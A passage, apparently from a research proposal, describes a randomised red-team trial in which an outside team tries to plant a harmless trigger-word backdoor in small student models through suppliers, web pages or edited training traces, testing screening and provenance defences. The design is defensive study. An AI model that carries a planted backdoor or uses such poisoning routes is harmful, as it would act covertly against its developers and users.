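A controlled trial would avoid this problem. Several developers could let an outside team try to plant a harmless behaviour, such as writing a certain word in response to a cue, in small student models. The team would have a fixed budget for each attempt and could go through a supplier, a web page or an edit to stored traces. The trial would randomly assign each attempt to one of four training pipelines, which would use screening, provenance checks, both or neither. All four would use the same success filter. The team should be free to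 choose its route because Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another.

The developers would mainly measure the share of attempts that produced a student with the planted behaviour. If provenance checks cut that share from 40% to 20%, about 80 attempts per pipeline would usually be enough to detect the difference. They would also compare how well the students did their ordinary work, since a pipeline can keep out poison by rejecting most of its data.

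After each successful attack, the team would tell the developer what behaviour it had planted but not how. The trial would measure how long the developer took to find the poisoned traces and how many clean ones it removed with them. If records of origin shortened this search but did not reduce the number of successful attacks, developers should keep them to help recover from poisoning and rely on other defences to prevent it.
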